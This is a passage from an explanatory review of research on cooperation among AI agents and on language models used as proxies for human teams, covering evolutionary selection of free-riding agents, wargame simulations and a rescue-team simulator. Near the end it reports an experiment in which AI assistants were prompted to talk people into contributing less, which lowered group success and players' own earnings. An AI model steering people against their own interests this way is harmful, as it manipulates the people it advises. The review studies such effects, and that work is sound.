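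Because the agents being tested already know the world, a drop in their performance is probably due to the new partners. Most of the background agents were trained with reinforcement learning, which saved enough labour for the first version to include about 85 scenarios. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced that version, also set out a plan to add stronger background agents as learning methods improved. That keeps the test difficult, but scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

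Concordia applies the idea to language models. It uses one to run open-ended worlds in text, like a tabletop role-playing game, in which agents negotiate, make promises, build reputations and punish one another. Unlike the members of a TeamGym team, these agents have partly conflicting interests. In 2024, researchers entered agents in a contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The contest was meant to measure cooperative intelligence. *Cooperative AI Contest*, the announcement by the organisers at the Cooperative AI Foundation, defines this as an agent's ability to achieve its own goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across varied environments and partners.

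*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) presents the contest's results and method. An agent does well if it finds and uses opportunities for mutual gain with unfamiliar partners and in unfamiliar situations. This is closer to how people might deploy such agents than Melting Pot's familiar worlds are, but it makes failures harder to diagnose, because the agent may have misread either the partner or the situation. The entries date from 2024, so their ranking is weak evidence about the models developers use now.

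## What spreads when successful agents are copied

In the experiments so far, the experimenter decides which agents play together. Outside the laboratory, people choose their own agents and will probably replace those that earn poorly. To study this, researchers add a second stage to the simulation. After the agents play in groups, each user compares results with another user, and some switch to the other's agent. The next round starts with the new mix of agents. Researchers call this copying process selection, by analogy with natural selection.

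### The copying rule

A common version is the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula of the same shape in physics. A user picks another user at random and copies that user's choice of agent with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−b × d)),

where d is the other user's payoff minus the user's own, and b is the strength of selection. If b = 1 and the other user is 2 units ahead, exp(−2) is about 0.14 and the probability is about 0.88. If the two have earned the same, it is 0.5. If the other user is 2 units behind, it is still 0.12, so people sometimes copy a worse choice. At b = 0 every comparison is a coin toss, and at a very high b people nearly always copy whoever is ahead.

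The effect of b depends on the scale of the payoffs. Huynh and colleagues set b to 1 and measure payoffs in the units of the game, so a lead of 5 units makes copying 99% likely. Willis and colleagues also set b to 1, but rescale payoffs so that the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 1. The biggest possible lead is then 1, so the probability of copying never exceeds 73% and selection is much weaker.

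### Comparisons within a group and across groups

Members of a collective-risk group share one pool and one lottery, so as long as p is below 1, whoever contributes less earns more on average than the others, whether or not the group reaches its target. This holds even for an agent that has just caused its group to fail, such as the Qwen agent that skips the last contribution in a group with five Gemini agents. At 90% risk, each Gemini agent then expects 2 units and the Qwen agent 2.2. A Gemini user who compares results with the Qwen user sees that Qwen leads by 0.2 units and switches to it with probability 0.55. But if the Qwen user looks at a Gemini agent from a group that reached the target, Gemini leads by 17.8 units, and the Qwen user is almost certain to switch.

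So the result depends on how often users compare themselves with people outside their own group. Suppose a population contains one Qwen agent, the rest are Gemini agents, and groups of six form at random. At 90% risk, Gemini agents averaged 20 units in all-Gemini groups and 9.2 units in groups that included a Qwen agent, some of which succeeded. The Qwen agent's average in these mixed groups works out to about 9.3 units.

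| Population | Chance that a Gemini agent has the Qwen agent in its group | Gemini average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| 7 | 83% | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| 30 | 17% | 18.1 | 9.3 |

In a population of six, the missed payment harms every agent equally, so the agents differ only by the small amount that Qwen saved. In a population of seven, some Gemini agents sometimes avoid the damage, which is enough to put Gemini ahead.

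### Selection among the five models

Huynh and colleagues carried out the full calculation for their five models, using the payoffs they had measured at every split of seats. They assume that new entrants are rare: when the whole population uses one model and a single user tries another, the new model either takes over or disappears before anyone tries a third. The probability of each takeover determines how much of the time, in the long run, the whole population uses each model.

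In a population of six, this process favours Qwen. At 90% risk, the selected groups reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if every model were equally likely to fill the group. Both figures describe groups of identical agents, because newcomers are rare. All-Qwen groups almost never succeed and groups of the other models usually do, so the 47% rate implies that Qwen makes up the whole population roughly half the time.

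In a population of 30, selection favours Gemini at 50% and 90% risk. The switch to Gemini happens once the population reaches seven or eight agents, which fits the arithmetic above. At 10% risk, Qwen wins in both populations because the expected loss from missing the target is smaller than the 2 units saved. One Qwen agent among 29 Gemini agents averages about 19.9 units, while the Gemini agents average about 19.8. Once Qwen has taken over, Qwen agents average about 19.8, although they would average 36 if none of them contributed anything.

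A large population does not guarantee that selection works well. Gemini contributes exactly the fair share, which happens to be the best a group can do when the risk is 50% or more. At 10% risk, contributing nothing would have been better, but none of the five models did that, so selection could not spread it.

### Thousands of strategies written in advance

Those calculations reuse results from six-seat games, in which each model is called for every move. Willis and colleagues study much larger groups by prompting a model for its strategy only once. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, at low reasoning effort to limit costs.

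Each model first describes a strategy in words, following a prompt that specifies one of two attitudes. The prompt for a "collective" strategy uses the word altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial, and the prompt for a "selfish" one uses individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested or selfish. In a second call, the same model turns its description into Python code. If the code crashes, the researchers discard it and request another version of the same description, but they keep code that runs and plays badly. This produced 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total.

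Writing in two steps lets the model plan before it deals with programming details and gives a person something readable to check before the agent runs. The code is fixed but can still react to other players. A typical collective strategy from Claude contributes in the first round and continues as long as at least half of the others do. If fewer do, it contributes with a probability that falls in steps from 70% to 25%. A typical selfish strategy from GPT withholds by default, contributes only after most of the others have contributed in several rounds, and always withholds in the last round.

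The strategies play three games of 20 rounds, and every move is a choice between two actions. One of the games is the forest harvest described at the start. In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or puts it into a pool, which doubles and is then shared equally. The simplified collective-risk game has no lottery. Everyone receives 2 units in any round in which at least half of the players contribute, and those who don't contribute keep 1 unit more.

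Before adding imitation, Willis and colleagues mixed each model's selfish and collective strategies in every proportion, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They scored each group's total payoff from 0%, the lowest total the rules allow, to 100%, the highest. No model was the most reliable in every setting. In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when every member was selfish, while all-selfish GPT groups came close to the minimum. In the collective-risk game, Claude's groups needed the fewest collective members, about 40%, to do well. In the forest, Gemini's groups of four did well whatever the mix, but even an all-collective group of 64 reached only 50%. Claude's and GPT's all-collective groups did well at every size. A developer who tested only groups of four would have picked Gemini for the forest and missed its weakness in larger groups.

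### What spread among 512 users

The imitation stage has 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, users play four or more games in random groups. Each user then compares payoffs with another random user and may copy that user's model and attitude, but not the exact strategy, which the other user may never have read. A user who switches draws a new strategy from the set for the new model and attitude. A user's model and attitude also each have a 0.25% chance per generation of changing at random. The simulation runs for 2,000 generations, and the table averages the last 100 generations over 100 runs.

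| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Forest | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Random changes alone would keep the collective share near 50%, so selection removed most collective users in groups of 64. Welfare was poor in all three games.

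The imitators' 23% in the collective-risk game is about what a group scores when nobody contributes, so they had in effect stopped preventing the disaster. Groups score lowest when they are one contributor short. With 64 players, a round with 31 contributors pays 33 units in total, a round without contributions pays 64, and the best possible round pays 160. Contributing nothing therefore scores (64 − 33)/(160 − 33), or 24%.

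The models that helped their groups most did not necessarily spread. In the public goods game with groups of 64, GPT's selfish strategies reached 65% of the population, although they had done badly when grouped together. Gemini's strategies, counting both attitudes, made up 18%. In the collective-risk game, GPT's selfish strategies reached 80%.

### Why collective strategies contribute too much

In the collective-risk game, the group earns the most when exactly half of the players contribute. Each further contribution costs 1 unit and adds nothing, so a group of 64 earns 128 units in a round if everyone contributes, compared with 160 if half do. Yet when Willis and colleagues ran the strategies through every possible history of a short four-player game, the collective ones contributed 70% of the time for Gemini, 79% for Claude and 91% for GPT.

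The agents probably couldn't do much better, because they can't communicate and see only how many others contributed in the last round. They can't arrange for half of the group to stop contributing, and if too many stop at once, the group misses the threshold. Luna's groups had the same difficulty when one of six players could safely skip the last payment. A strategy aimed at group success will tend to contribute when stopping is so risky.

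But the surplus lets selfish users earn more than contributors. In a group with 50 contributors out of 64, a player who withholds earns 3 units and does no harm, while a contributor earns 2. Users notice the difference and copy the selfish setup, so the surplus shrinks.

Copying does not stop at the threshold either. With exactly 32 contributors, a contributor who stops gets 1 unit instead of 2 because the whole group loses its benefit, so the best response is to keep contributing. But a user who copies successful people doesn't work this out. The user sees somebody with 3 units and switches, which helps to bring down the payoff that made switching attractive. A population of imitators can therefore leave a Nash equilibrium that no player who understood the game well would have left.

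### Larger groups and larger populations

Huynh and colleagues found that a larger population helped when group size stayed at six, while Willis and colleagues found that larger groups hurt when the population stayed at 512. These results don't conflict, because the two simulations changed different variables. Selection can favour cooperative agents if their groups do noticeably better than other groups, which requires the groups to differ.

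Random groups of 64 all have nearly the same mix of collective and selfish users, while small groups vary more. If half of the users are collective, about one in 16 random groups of four is entirely collective, but a group of 64 essentially never is. Willis and colleagues suggest that this is why collective users survived in small groups in the public goods game and the forest. The occasional all-collective group earns so much that its members' setup spreads, even though collective users in mixed groups earn less than the selfish users beside them.

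Lucky groupings are probably not the whole explanation. Increasing the number of games per generation from 4 to 16 made a user's average depend much less on luck, but barely changed the results. Group size also alters the incentives directly. A player who puts a unit into the public pool gets half of it back in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. A logger in a group of four also suffers more from the damage that their own intensive harvest does to the forest. So some of the difference would presumably remain even if every group had the same mix of attitudes.

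An experimenter can also let whole groups compete, so that the group with the higher average payoff replaces the other. The group whose average Qwen lowered to about 2 units would then lose to an all-Gemini group averaging 20, and Qwen's 0.2-unit lead over its partners would no longer help it spread. Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues (2026) compared selection on individuals with selection on groups in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents*. According to Huynh and colleagues, prompts that evolved under individual selection collapsed into defection, while group selection kept them prosocial.

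Whether groups can be selected by their payoffs in practice depends on who chooses the agents. A company that runs a team of agents can judge the team by its joint result and replace the whole team. If each agent works for a different user, nobody can choose the group. Selecting groups by their payoffs also won't always increase contributions. In the original collective-risk game at 10% risk, the group with the highest average payoff is the one that contributes nothing.

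### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Both simulations assume that users can see how well others are doing. Willis and colleagues imagine users telling one another which model and instructions they use and roughly how satisfied they are. If users misjudge these reports at random, payoffs have less influence on copying, which is similar to lowering b. A consistent bias in whom they hear from would matter more. Users who mostly compare results with people in their own group would favour whoever pays least, as in the population of six, however large the wider population is.

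Both models also leave out brand loyalty and the cost of setting up a new agent, so switching is free. Suppose users subtract a switching cost of 1 unit from the payoff difference. The Gemini user from the failed group, who is 0.2 units behind Qwen, now copies with probability 0.31 instead of 0.55. A Qwen user who is 17.8 units behind a successful Gemini user still switches almost every time. In this example, the cost makes the harmful switch less likely and barely affects the useful one, but a free-rider with a large lead would still attract imitators.

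Willis and colleagues tested the strength of selection directly. The table shows welfare at three values of b.

| | b = 0.25 | b = 1 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible chance of copying | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Public goods, groups of 4 | 71% | 65% | 49% |
| Collective risk, groups of 4 | 67% | 57% | 56% |
| Forest, groups of 4 | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| Public goods, groups of 64 | 19% | 4% | 1% |
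| Collective risk, groups of 64 | 26% | 23% | 24% |
| Forest, groups of 64 | 24% | 15% | 8% |

Groups of 64 do badly at every value of b, so that finding is fairly robust within these games. In the forest game with groups of four, welfare improves as b rises from 0.25 to 4, even though the collective share falls from 61% to 12%. This is because 87% of users end up with Gemini's selfish strategies, which work well in small groups. The attitude named in the prompt is therefore a poor substitute for observing the agent's behavior.

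The winners in Huynh and colleagues' analysis are less certain. They stay the same under stronger selection, in larger populations and when the researchers resample the games, but they change under weak selection or when one candidate model is removed. The payoffs also come from a single prompt, so different wording might produce a different winner. Selection within a single group would still reward agents that pay little.

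The assumption that new entrants are rare is convenient but poorly fits the market for AI models, where many products coexist and developers keep releasing new ones. Willis and colleagues allow two or three random changes per generation among their 512 users, and several combinations of model and attitude can then survive together. In the public goods game with groups of four, none of the six combinations held more than 27% of the population.

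New entrants can also introduce bias. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses an experiment in which the more successful half of the agents survived each generation and gave advice to newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation rose over ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o. Selection might explain this, but each model might also tend to rewrite any advice to be more or less cooperative. The market study therefore includes a condition without selection to measure how far strategies drift on their own. This bias is much less of a problem in the work of Willis and colleagues, because their users draw from fixed sets of strategies and random changes favour no model or attitude.

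Random mixing may matter most. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents in networks played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each does better by defecting but both do better if neither does. Their prompts evolved over 100 generations, and cooperation persisted in every network, though its stability depended heavily on the network's structure. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also finds that a cooperative bias survives selection, among 12 agents in the same kind of game, and notes an apparent tension with the results for hundreds of agents. The number of players per game may explain this tension, because an agent in a pair can defect against a defector alone, while withholding a contribution in an anonymous group of 64 also punishes the other contributors.

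## How simulated teams compare with human teams

The users who copy one another's agents in these simulations follow a formula, and real customers might behave differently. The same doubt applies to any human proxy, an artificial agent that replaces a human participant in a study. Researchers use proxies because recruiting people is slow and expensive, and because they can't expose a real crew to a reactor accident to study its response.

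A model used as a proxy for a person might choose as a person would when it acts alone, but discuss its choices with teammates in a way that no human team does. Even if it matched people in both respects, it might not show how people treat partners they believe to be artificial. Individual choices are the easiest of the three to compare, because a researcher can put the same question to people and models.

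### Choosing between stag and hare

In *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, Justus and Baber compared language models with people on the grid-based stag hunt. They reused 15 boards from an earlier study, in which 30 people with little experience of game theory had looked at a small grid and chosen to hunt the stag or a hare. Two judges who knew game theory had done the same. Instead of a picture, the language models received a description that gave the distance from each hunter to the stag and to the nearest hare, stated the rewards (5 for a shared stag, 1 for a hare) and asked for a one-word answer.

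Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of choices agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, matched the judges in 80% of its choices. Chance would have produced a match in about 50%, so the model scored 30 points above chance out of a possible 50, a kappa of 0.60.

| | Choices that match the judges | Kappa | Share choosing the stag |
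|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 0.60 | 49% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 79% | 0.58 | 37% |
| Ordinary participants | 53% | 0.07 | 58% |

The judges chose the stag 45% of the time. Ordinary participants chose it more often than the judges or either of these models, and their choices matched the judges' only slightly more often than chance. The two models therefore resemble experts and would be poor substitutes for typical people in an experiment. A third model, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, answered "stag" almost regardless of the board.

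Justus and Baber do not report how often the models agreed with the ordinary participants, but their other figures limit the possible range. Because there are only two possible answers, a model and a person agree when both match the judges or both differ from them. If the model matches the judges 80% of the time and the person 53%, they must agree with each other between 33% and 73% of the time.

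Another useful benchmark would be how often two ordinary participants agree with each other. If they rarely do, no single agent could match them all, and a low score would not be evidence of a flaw in the model. The evidence is also limited, with only 15 boards. The counts for people add up to 150 decisions, although 30 people judging 15 boards would make 450. Both larger models date from 2024, so newer ones might do better or worse.

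### Asking a model to be cautious

Researchers in the earlier study sorted the human players by strategy into cooperative, neutral and risk-minimising groups. In their second experiment, Justus and Baber tried to produce similar variety by adding one sentence to the prompt, such as "You are risk averse." They gave each version of a model a risk index, the number of hares chosen minus the number of stags, divided by 15. A player who picks ten hares and five stags scores 0.33. Justus and Baber call scores above 0.2 risk-averse and scores below −0.2 risk-seeking.

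The added sentence moved both of the larger models in the intended direction. Without it, Llama was close to neutral and Mixtral leaned towards hares. In one example from the article, the partner stands one step from the stag and two from a hare. The standard prompt produces "stag" and the risk-averse prompt produces "hare".

This shows that a researcher can easily get different players out of one model, but it is weaker evidence that those players resemble different people. The models ran at a temperature of zero, which removes nearly all randomness from the replies, so each prompt yields roughly one fixed player instead of a population. The researcher still needs data from people to decide how many cautious and how many daring players to include.

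The index also counts every choice of stag as risk-seeking. With these rewards, though, even the cautious square-root player described earlier should choose stag if the partner is more than 45% likely to join. A fairly cautious person who sees the partner standing beside the stag might therefore sensibly choose it. If a model answers "hare" in that position, the answer could reflect extreme caution, a low estimate of the chance that the partner will join, or just an association between the words "risk averse" and the safer-sounding option. Varying the partner's reliability under each prompt would help to distinguish these explanations.

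### Walking to the target

In the third experiment, Justus and Baber had ten people steer a hunter around the grid for nine rounds each, with a partner they did not know was scripted. The two larger models then played in the same environment, one move per prompt. The researchers drew the paths, compared them by eye, and concluded that the models' routes resembled human ones, with small variations.

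This test is easy to pass on a 5 × 5 grid. Only five shortest routes lead to a stag four squares to the right and one down, so any two players who want the stag and walk directly to it will move in similar ways. The researchers also compared the models with one chosen participant at a time, and list a direct comparison with human participants as future work. A stronger test would count how often a model predicts a person's next move on boards that offer a real choice.

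The article's payoff formula also contains an error. It gives 1 to a hunter who goes for the stag alone and 0 to the partner who takes a hare, but in a stag hunt these rewards are reversed. Under the printed rewards, going for the stag could never leave a hunter worse off than taking a hare, so the game would involve no strategic risk. The prompts give the correct rewards, so this is probably only a printing error, at least for the models.

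### Experts and models in a wargame

Comparing teams is harder because they also have to reach a decision. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts, divided them into 48 teams and had them advise a fictional US president in a crisis near Taiwan. In the first move, each team recommended when US forces could open fire and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, each team planned a response after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The game offered 21 actions in all, and no combination was designed to be best.

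GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game, with 80 simulated games in each set-up. A single model played each team by reading descriptions of six players, writing out their discussion and then choosing the actions. The human teams were smaller, with four or five members on average.

| | Actions chosen about as often as by experts, out of 21 | Aggressive second move after an aggressive first | Aggressive second move after a de-escalating first |
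|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

GPT-3.5 was the oldest and weakest of the three models, but it came closest to the experts in how often it chose each action. GPT-4 came closest in how strongly a team's first move predicted its second. The best proxy therefore depends on which behavior a researcher wants to reproduce. A finding that a model chose an action about as often as the experts means that the test found no statistically significant difference, but with 48 human teams it could have missed a fairly large one.

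The discussions were the least human part of the simulations. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to argue their way to an agreement. Lamparth and colleagues call this pattern "farcical harmony". GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote somewhat better discussions than GPT-3.5.

Still, lengthening these discussions made all three models choose more aggressive actions. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this brought the balance between aggressive and de-escalating actions closer to the experts'. But it also made the models choose more actions in total, which moved their totals further from the experts'.

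Changing the descriptions of the players had no significant effect on either move for any of the models. Lamparth and colleagues varied the players' age, gender and professional background, and also tried teams made up entirely of "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths". This is surprising because one sentence about risk was enough to change the choice in the stag hunt. Traits that affect choices in a simple game may not do so in a complicated one. One plausible explanation is that "risk averse" points fairly directly to one of two answers, whereas a character description in a long military briefing has to influence a written discussion, which then has to influence the choice.

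All three models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to produce fewer farcical discussions. They also left open whether using a separate model for each player would work better than having a single model write every player's part.

### A simulated rescue team

*Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate agent for each team member. Its system, VirT-Lab, lets a researcher describe a team and a place in ordinary language and then watch the agents move, act and talk on a map. The agents run on GPT-4o-mini.

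To compare the simulation with human teams, the researchers used data from an experiment in which teams of three people searched for 35 victims in the video game Minecraft. One member carried victims, one treated them and one cleared obstacles. The researchers gave the simulated agents the same roles and the participants' average traits, and ran the mission 20 times. Afterwards, each agent filled in a questionnaire adapted from the one the human participants had answered.

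The human ratings were higher on all six dimensions: communication, coordination, trust, emerging leadership, confidence in the team and team processes. The gap was largest for coordination and leadership and smallest for trust. Almutairi and colleagues take the small gap in trust as a sign that the agents approximated how people judge their teammates' reliability. But they had set trust high in ten runs and low in the other ten, so the average trust rating partly reflects those settings.

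A bigger problem is that this comparison uses questionnaire answers, not behaviour. A team that rates its coordination highly may not be well coordinated, and a language model can produce a rating without drawing on anything that happened in the mission. One of the 12 people who tried VirT-Lab in a separate user study noticed that agents' interview answers did not always match what the agents had done. The 12 users rated the realism of the agents' behaviour at 3.3 out of 5 on average. The three with the most simulation experience gave it 3.0, and the novices gave it 3.6.

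In another experiment, the agents rescued all 35 victims on the easiest map in an average of 731 steps, and still rescued everyone, in 718 steps, when the researchers prevented them from talking. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the difference means little, but talking clearly wasn't essential. Removing the agents' memories did slow them down, to 1,062 steps, presumably because they searched the same rooms again. Agents that can manage equally well in silence are poor evidence about human communication, however natural their conversations look, because the task does not penalise them for communicating badly. In ALEM, by contrast, Gemini's teams coordinated much worse without messages.

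### Simulated crews and two real accidents

*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated teams with the historical record of two nuclear accidents, Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, where poor communication and deference to superiors contributed to the outcome. For each accident, three agents play members of the control-room crew, from a senior figure down to an operator. All three run on DeepSeek-V3.2 but have different role descriptions. In each round, the program tells the agents what happened at the plant according to the historical timeline, and they respond in order of rank.

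A second program reads the transcript and scores five features, including how long the simulated crew took to reach the right diagnosis and how often members suppressed a concern. A run passes only if every score relevant to the simulated accident falls in a range based on the historical record. Ten of 23 valid runs passed for Three Mile Island, and 10 of 19 for Chernobyl. In the passing runs for Three Mile Island, the simulated crew took 135 minutes on average to reach the right diagnosis, compared with 138 in the real accident.

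That agreement is partly due to the moderator, an additional agent that checks after each round whether any crew member has departed from history, for example by finding the fault too early or by challenging a superior who in reality went unchallenged. If so, it sends that member a hidden correction before the next round. The moderator was on in every reported run. Because it steers agents away from solving the problem early, the long delay is partly a product of the design. So is the suppression of concerns, which the scoring program put at 100% in every valid run.

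Xiao and colleagues point out that every failed run failed on the same score, the share of incorrect procedures, and that this score was erratic, ranging from 0 to 100% in both scenarios. They blame the scoring and conclude that the simulation is better than its pass rate suggests. They may be right, but the steadier scores are also the ones the moderator protects most directly.

The pilot runs without the moderator are more informative about the agents. In these runs, the agents tended to find the correct diagnosis earlier than the real crew, abandon mistaken beliefs that the real crew held on to, and challenge their superiors. Language models may be less prone than people to these failures under pressure, since they do not get tired or have careers to lose. Alternatively, the model may have recognised the accidents, which are two of the most famous in history, and used information about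 how they ended. Testing the agents on fictional accidents at a similar plant, and comparing them with human crews in a training simulator, would help to separate these explanations.

The agents in this study disagreed too much to match the history they were supposed to repeat, while the wargame players agreed too much. Researchers therefore can't safely assume that every simulated team needs correcting for language models being too agreeable. The error depends on the task and on how the researcher builds the team.

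### People who send an agent to play for them

In groups that mix people and artificial agents, people might adjust to the agents in ways that no proxy trained or prompted on all-human groups would show. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, where real participants, mostly university students, played the standard collective-risk game at a 90% risk of loss.

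| Condition | Who plays | Participants | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Six people | 72 | 12 |
| Delegate | Six agents, each picked by a person from a menu of five | 90 | 15 |
| Customise | Six agents, each configured by a person | 48 | 8 |
| Hybrid | Three people and three agents | 48 | 16 |

The menu had three agents that always pay 0, 2 or 4 units and two that react to the others. A reciprocal agent pays only if the other five paid at least 10 units in the previous round, and a compensator pays only if they paid 10 or less. Participants saw the agents' rules labelled with neutral letters instead of these names. All the agents stop paying once the group has reached its target, so none of them wastes money as Grok did.

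The two reactive rules have very different effects in a group with one free-rider. Suppose five reciprocal agents open with 2 units each and the sixth member pays nothing. Each reciprocal agent sees 8 units from the others, which is below 10, so all five stop paying and never start again. Five compensators in the same position would keep paying, but at 2 units each per round they would collect only 100 units in ten rounds, so they would have to pay more than 2 in some rounds to save the group.

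More groups reached the target when people delegated to agents than when they played for themselves, whether they chose an agent from a short menu or configured their own. The improvement is unlikely to be due only to the menu steering people towards cooperative rules, because those who configured their own agents could choose from more than 800 combinations of settings.

Delegation also changes when people decide. A person who plays directly can lose patience in round 7 or skip the last payment, while a person who picks an agent commits to a rule before seeing what anybody else does. This early commitment could account for much of the benefit, though the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. In earlier studies that Domingos and colleagues review, people who acted through agents were fairer in some experiments, but designed more calculating agents for negotiations.

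The improvement was smaller in the hybrid groups. Their agents came from groups that had succeeded in the customise condition, so they should have been good partners. Participants knew that some members were agents but not which ones. When asked afterwards, they tended to assume that the agents had contributed less than the people. This belief could harm cooperation if it leads people to give up on the group, or help it if they contribute more to cover for the agents.

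These are small samples. In the customise condition, one group more or less changes the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, and the control groups came from a separate experiment. (The article also gives a total of 174 participants for the three conditions with agents, but the numbers for each condition add up to 186.)

### Compensation in both directions

*The art of compensation* (2022) uses a mathematical model instead of human participants to study how people might adapt to artificial partners in the same kind of game. The model represents people as simulated individuals who adjust their behaviour according to what earns them more, while the artificial agents follow fixed rules. The adaptive individuals stop contributing and exploit the agents when the agents already contribute enough to meet the threshold, but they contribute more to compensate when the agents contribute little and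 the risk is high.

To see why, suppose that in the standard game three players are agents with known contributions and three are risk-neutral people, who contribute the rest of the 120 units in equal shares. As before, a person will contribute x units only if x is at most 40 times the risk.

| Each agent pays | Each person must pay | Lowest risk at which paying is worthwhile | Each person keeps |
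|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | – | 40 |
| 30 | 10 | 25% | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 50% | 20 |
| 10 | 30 | 75% | 10 |
| 0 | 40 | 100% | 0 |

If each agent contributes 10 more units, each person can contribute 10 fewer, and the group does no better than before. But more generous agents help where the people would otherwise have failed. At a risk of 40%, for example, people have a reason to contribute 10 units each but not 20.

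Generous agents can also remove the trap in which everyone pays nothing because they expect the others to pay nothing. At 90% risk, a person who pays nothing and gambles on keeping all 40 units gets 4 on average. If the three agents pay 30 each, the group needs only 30 more units, which one person can supply and still keep 10. Paying the 30 is then better than paying nothing, even for someone who expects nothing from the other two people.

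*The art of compensation* warns that such agents could raise the success rate while making the people around them less cooperative, so a designer who judges the agents only by whether groups succeed would miss part of their effect. The hybrid experiment with students does not test this prediction, because the model assumes that people know what their artificial partners will do, and the students did not even know which partners were artificial.

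### Assistants that argue for paying more or less

Artificial agents can also influence a group without being members of it. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,283 people online for 307 games. This is by far the largest of the experiments with people described here. In each of five rounds, every player receives 10 tokens and decides how many to contribute. A group of five needs 30 tokens, or 6 each. If it falls short, there is an 80% chance that everyone loses the tokens they kept in that round. Players see the group's total but not what each member contributed.

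In the control condition, people chose how much to contribute. In the others, they made a first choice, received a message or talked with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, and made a final choice. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for higher contributions in some games and lower ones in others. In half of the assistant conditions, it also adapted its arguments to whether the player had scored as cooperative or individualistic on a questionnaire. Everyone in a group had the same kind of assistant.

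| Condition | Rounds that met the target, out of 5 | Average contribution | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative assistant | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative assistant, personalised | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish assistant | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish assistant, personalised | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

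The cooperative assistants helped mainly in the first round, and their effect faded after that. The selfish assistants had a larger effect, which lasted throughout the game. The personalised selfish assistant lowered the average contribution by only 0.9 tokens, but the number of successful rounds fell by almost half because the average dropped from just above the required 6 tokens to below it.

The selfish assistants did not benefit even the people they advised. A group that paid exactly 6 tokens each in every round would have earned a bonus of $1.00 per player, and a group that paid nothing would have averaged $0.50. With the personalised selfish assistant, players contributed more than half of their tokens and earned $0.49. Advice to pay a little less might have benefited one player if the others in the group had no such assistant. When all five players received this advice, they lost the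 protection and most of the money they had paid towards it.

Møller and colleagues worry that AI seems better at undermining cooperation than at building it. The result is important, but the experiment gave the selfish assistants more opportunity to have an effect. They typically suggested cutting a contribution by 2 or 3 tokens, while the cooperative ones suggested adding 1. Groups without an assistant also met the target three times out of four, so the success rate had much more room to fall than to rise. An experiment with equally large suggestions, in a game where groups without an assistant succeed about half the time, would show how much of the difference remains.

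The assistants' effects depended on the type of player. Compared with the control condition, only the selfish assistants changed average contributions among players classed as cooperative, and only the personalised cooperative assistant did so among individualistic players. The wargame simulations were insensitive to much starker descriptions of character, so simulations of that kind could not have predicted which people each message would affect.

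### What a human proxy has to reproduce

Matching the average person's behavior is the easiest requirement for a simulated agent, but it is not enough for a task with a threshold. Suppose people in the standard collective-risk game contribute 20 units on average, but each is equally likely to contribute 16 or 24. A group of six reaches the target of 120 if at least three members contribute 24, which happens 66% of the time. Six simulated agents that always contribute 20 match the human average but reach the target in every game.

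The researcher therefore also needs the right variety of simulated players. Prompts can produce different players, as the stag hunt experiment shows, but producing a cautious player does not tell the researcher how many people are cautious or how strongly caution affects their choices. A description may also not change behaviour at all, as the wargame's pacifists and sociopaths show. Researchers can detect both problems by comparing the spread of choices, as well as the average, with data from people.

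A simulation can have the right mix of individuals and still get the group result wrong if its agents respond to one another differently from real people. The 66% above assumes that the six people choose independently. Success becomes more likely if people contribute more when they see the group falling behind, and less likely if they become discouraged. The evidence for simulated teams is weakest on how members respond to one another. The wargame players hardly argued, VirT-Lab's agents could manage without talking, and the simulated reactor crews needed hidden corrections to repeat real crews' mistakes. None of these studies compared, step by step, how people and agents changed their behaviour in response to a teammate.

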